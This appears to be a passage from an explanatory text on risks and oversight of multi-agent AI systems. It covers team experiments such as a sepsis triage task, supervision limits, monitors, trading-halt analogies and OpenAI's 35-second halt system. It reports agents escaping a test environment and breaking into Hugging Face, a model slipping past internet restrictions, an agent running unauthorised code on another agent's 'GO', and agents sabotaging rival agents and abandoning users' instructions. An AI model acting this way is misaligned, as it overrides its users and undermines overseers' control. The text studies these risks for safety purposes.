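Agents can also fail as a group when they share a goal and divide the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model. In each team, one agent managed the project and gave each of the eight programmers a part of it. The programmers could not message one another.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, the program had to treat at least 27 of them, which would bring the average cost to $1,445 even if it treated nobody else. The agents could not meet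 both goals, so they had to choose which one to sacrifice.

The teams accepted more missed patients than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two other models. In another task, where limiting misinformation conflicted with attracting readers to a news site, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A company could not have predicted either result from the model's capability or from its performance on the other task.

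Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The Mythos Preview teams were less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did discover it. The experimenters credited a team with a step if any of its nine agents took it, so the teams did worse despite having more chances.

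Controlling for these three behaviours removed 84 percent of the average gap between single agents and teams. The experimenters observed the behaviours rather than assigning them, so the behaviours may not have caused the gap. The language model that classified them also knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its judgements, although it had to support them with quotations. In the news task, controlling for the behaviours removed only 16 percent of the gap, and that reduction could be due to chance.

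The table shows how much several changes raised the safety score above that of an ordinary team, averaged over five models. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Change | Sepsis, percentage points | News, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Named safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
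| Specification and safety lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work. The specification hardly changed how often agents tested the program, so it probably worked by making them more cautious. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety did not reliably help either, perhaps because each still had eight colleagues who might act instead.

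Greater safety directly raised costs in both tasks. A program could catch every case of sepsis by treating every patient at $4,000 each, so the score measures which goal a team favoured rather than how well it programmed. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent as their benchmark because it shows how the model decides when given the whole problem, but the single agent's choice is not necessarily correct.

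They also tested teams of 11 or 12 agents writing proposals for consulting clients, some of whom wanted help with predatory lending or evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the teams' ethics scores above the single agent's. All the experiments used Claude models, and all the agents in a team worked towards the same goal.

### How much a person can supervise

A person could take the safety lead's role, but people read slowly. The agents on OpenAI's message board produced more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take about 583 hours. Keeping up would have required about five people reading around the clock, or fifteen working eight-hour shifts, and they would have had no time to check whether what they read was true.

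Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can manage by comparing how long a machine can run unattended with how much attention it then needs:

$$\text{machines per person}\approx\frac{\text{time unattended}}{\text{attention needed}}+1$$

If a robot can work alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one person can manage about six. In an experiment reported in 2009, Michael Lewis and colleagues had people direct simulated robots in a search for disaster victims. Performance improved when the number of robots rose from four to eight, but got worse when it rose to twelve.

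A person can direct many more robots by commanding them as a group and letting them coordinate the details. But a group takes time to respond, which makes it hard to know when to intervene. Suppose a swarm covers half of the remaining turn every minute, and its operator orders it to turn from 0 to 90 degrees. After one minute it is at 45 degrees. If the operator decides that the command was too weak and orders 135 degrees, the swarm reaches 90 degrees a minute later and keeps turning. Lewis, Katia Sycara and their colleagues call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence". They found that a new command can do more harm if it arrives before a swarm has settled from the last one.

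Waiting is riskier when agents are breaking into another company's computers. OpenAI therefore uses models to monitor other models and alert people to serious problems. It estimates that this takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Automated readers make mistakes too, as Wijk and colleagues found when they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the message board. A monitor can also judge only what an agent's reasoning and actions reveal.

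### Changing how agents influence one another

Overseers can also change the conditions that let a pattern form. The right change depends on what is causing the pattern, and each has drawbacks.

| Measure | What it acts on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cut or weaken connections | Influence between agents | Agents lose useful information |
| Add randomness | Identical timing or choices | Some choices get worse |
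| Mix different models | Shared preferences and faults | More combinations to test |
| Add steering agents | The majority or average that others follow | An attacker can do the same |
| Name a responsible agent | Problems that fall between jobs | The group depends on that agent |
| Halt the population | All activity the halt can reach | Lost work and a difficult restart |

Cutting every connection would free the group stuck on B in the earlier example. If an operator hid the list and asked each of the 50 agents once, and each had a 69 percent chance of choosing A, the chance that most would choose A is more than 99 percent. An operator could therefore collect the agents' independent choices before letting them discuss anything. This works for a vote, but agents that need a common file format must still find a way to agree.

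Cutting only some of the connections can backfire. In Passaro and colleagues' simulations, giving each Phi-4 agent fewer neighbours made it easier for persistent agents to overturn a convention. The operator must also find every connection, which OpenAI failed to do in July.

Randomness can prevent agents from acting at the same moment, as random timers do for routers. It can also stop a majority from sustaining itself, but a small adjustment may not be enough. Language models have a setting called temperature that controls how random their output is. When De Marzo and colleagues varied it between 0.1 and 0.5, two models' tendency to follow the majority barely changed.

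An operator could instead replace some of the agents' choices with coin tosses. In the example where b is 2 and h is 0.2, replacing 15 percent of the choices would leave the group with no stable majority for B, so it would drift back to A. However, the coin tosses would also weaken the majority for A, which would settle at about 91 percent, compared with 99 percent if the group had reached A without them.

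Mixing models is a remedy for shared faults, since a fault in one model need not exist in another. But most of the nine models leaned the same way on the same issues, especially if they came from the same family. De Marzo and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data and similar training goals explain this. A company that bought from three suppliers might therefore get less variety than it expected. It would also have more to test, because five models can form 26 different mixtures, even ignoring proportions. Minegishi and colleagues found that mixed groups can also adopt the strongest model's habits.

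### Steering a group through a few members

Engineers can steer a network by fixing the behaviour of a few members, which then pull on the rest as a stubborn agent does. This method is called pinning control. In the earlier line of three agents, A took 20 steps to rise from 0 to 8.4 when C was fixed at 9. If the engineer fixed B, the middle agent, at 9 instead, A would pass 8.4 in seven steps, because B influences both ends directly.

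Steering agents are most effective when they push toward the option the others already prefer. According to De Marzo and colleagues' formula, when b is 2 and h is 0.2, three agents that always chose A would be enough to move 50 agents stuck on B to A. Moving them from A to B would take about 20 agents that always chose B. After either change, the operator could remove the added agents and the group would keep its new choice.

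The formula assumes that every agent sees everyone's choice and that the operator knows which option is better. An attacker could use the same method. De Marzo and colleagues point out that agents respond to the majority they observe, so a few accounts that post often enough can have the influence of many. An overseer who relies on certain agents to steer the population would have to protect those agents and limit how much any other member can post.

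### What trading halts show

Garcia asks in his slides whether AI agents could synchronise in the way that causes a flash crash, a sudden collapse in prices followed by a quick recovery. The best-known flash crash, on 6 May 2010, was a test of stopping a population of machines. That day, an automated program began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to the joint investigation by the two US market regulators, the program was set to sell at 9 percent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster.

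The futures lost more than 5 percent of their value in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's software automatically paused trading in them for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The timing suggests that the pause stopped the feedback, although nobody can test what would have happened without it.

But the pause applied only to the futures. Many individual shares kept falling as buyers withdrew, and some sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from their earlier levels. A halt that covers one part of a connected system can leave the rest running.

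Regulators then introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. On 24 August 2015, these pauses stopped trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold many shares. This made it harder for traders to keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, which they normally do by buying one and selling the other.

A halt can also cause the rush it is meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. When trading resumed after the first pause on 7 January, the market reached the 7 percent limit within about two minutes. The authorities suspended the rule after four trading days. Investors had a reason to sell before the market closed, but this effect is hard to separate from ordinary panic because prices near a limit are usually falling anyway.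 Agents that knew what would trigger a halt might have a similar reason to act before it happened.

A halt is also a common cause, so operators would need to stagger the restart to avoid a retry storm.

### OpenAI's central halt

In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a way to halt models running on its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job receives an identifier. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. After someone stops the job, Control Room refuses all its further requests. Stopping a job's output can take up to 35 seconds because the system temporarily stores permissions to handle the large number of requests.

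The halt does not depend on the researchers' own code, which changes often and may be faulty. If Control Room fails, it refuses every request, so a breakdown stops the models instead of leaving them unsupervised. But a fault in this central service could interrupt all the research that depends on it. The halt stops only the models. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a job's other programs may keep running, so a script that an agent had already started might continue.

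Overseers can take much longer to decide to stop a model than to stop it. In September, a model in training used a gap in its internet restrictions to reach an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began examining it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand two and a half hours later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", which a faster switch would not have removed.

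The July incident had a similar weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one of the company's teams had noticed in late May that agents were using a message board, but the people who handled the security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who must respond to an alert, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Agents could post about 200 messages in those 30 minutes at the rate of the July board's first three hours. OpenAI wants severe cases to eventually trigger a fully automatic shutdown.

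OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. It made this estimate after the break-in, having made its monitors better at recognising the kinds of behaviour involved. CIOL points out that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room or how many false alerts have led it to stop a job.

Overseers can also change the connections between agents. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape their closed environments or contact agents they should be isolated from. This tests the population as well as its members, but if the models find no way out, one may still exist.

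OpenAI is also trying to change how agents respond to one another. In July, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. OpenAI is building training exercises that teach models to distrust such instructions, and rewarding models for stopping when a task is impossible. Each research job that uses agents now needs an approved safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. However, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases of that standard an aspiration and says that making them as rigorous as those in aviation is difficult.

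### What coordination is good for

Preventing agents from coordinating would also prevent them from doing useful work together. The Harvard sensors and the Kilobots, for example, coordinated without depending on a central controller that could fail.

Anthropic tested the benefit with 45 agents searching for security weaknesses in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own computer and the same instructions, and all could use a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, other agents worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code.

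With Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 weaknesses and the independent ones found 21. These totals overstate the advantage of coordination, because the 45 coordinating agents processed 27 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) and the independent agents processed 6.5 million. About half of the coordinating agents' findings were also outside the core code, which the independent agents were told to search. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token.

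Coordination changed which weaknesses the agents found. The coordinating agents built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of weakness and chose where to search. Both groups found the same 12 weaknesses, but the coordinating agents missed nine that the independent agents found. A company that wanted to find as many weaknesses as possible would have reason to use both methods.

Agents gain less when their work is closely connected. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game together. Older models produced many conflicting changes that never became part of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files, while Sonnet 5 shared files and still combined most of its work. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad. Naming a leader may therefore help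 when a group is neglecting a problem its members could solve, as in the sepsis task, but not when they lack the skill.

### Groups with several owners

OpenAI could stop every agent on its computers because it owned them all. When agents belong to different people, each owner may give reasonable instructions and still contribute to a harmful result. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model it tested, agents began to sabotage their rivals without being instructed to, for example by disabling their accounts or repeatedly shutting down their programs.

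Agents running Mythos 5 then reached a truce in 98 percent of runs, while in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 the conflict ended by force or never ended. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest between the three versions, and the losers abandoned their instructions. Two of the three users would therefore not have got what they asked for, and nobody had consulted them.

It is unclear who should be held responsible for such a group. Holding each owner responsible for their own agent works when one agent disables another's account, but less well when a thousand agents each send a modest number of requests and together overload a service. The operator of a shared space may be best placed to prevent harm, because it can limit requests, keep records and stop all the agents. But agents can gather somewhere without the operator's consent, as they did on the German wiki. A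 developer whose model runs many of the agents may know that they tend to act alike, but not where its customers will use them.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, addresses these problems. As Srinivasan and colleagues summarise it, the report distinguishes miscoordination, where agents that share a goal fail to fit their actions together; conflict, where agents with opposed goals fight; and collusion, where agents that should compete cooperate instead. The distinction matters to an overseer because better communication could reduce miscoordination but make collusion easier, as it did among Anthropic's pricing agents. Hammond and colleagues recommend testing models together as well as individually, and developing secure ways for agents to interact.

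Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind go further in *Distributional AGI Safety*, also from 2025. They argue that very general capabilities might first appear in a network of specialised agents instead of in one powerful model, so safety measures must apply to the network. They propose that agents trade inside controlled markets, partly or wholly closed off from the ordinary economy. Transactions would follow rules and leave records that people could audit, and agents would build reputations.

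These markets would need boundaries that agents cannot get past, and the agents in July got out of an environment that OpenAI had tested beforehand. Reputation is also harder to establish for software than for people. Anthropic observes that an owner can copy or repurpose an agent, so one with a bad record could return under a new name. Tying each agent to an identifiable owner would make this harder, but it would also reduce privacy and give considerable power to whoever keeps the register of owners. Closed markets could also exclude small developers, and owners who found the rules expensive to follow might let their agents trade elsewhere.
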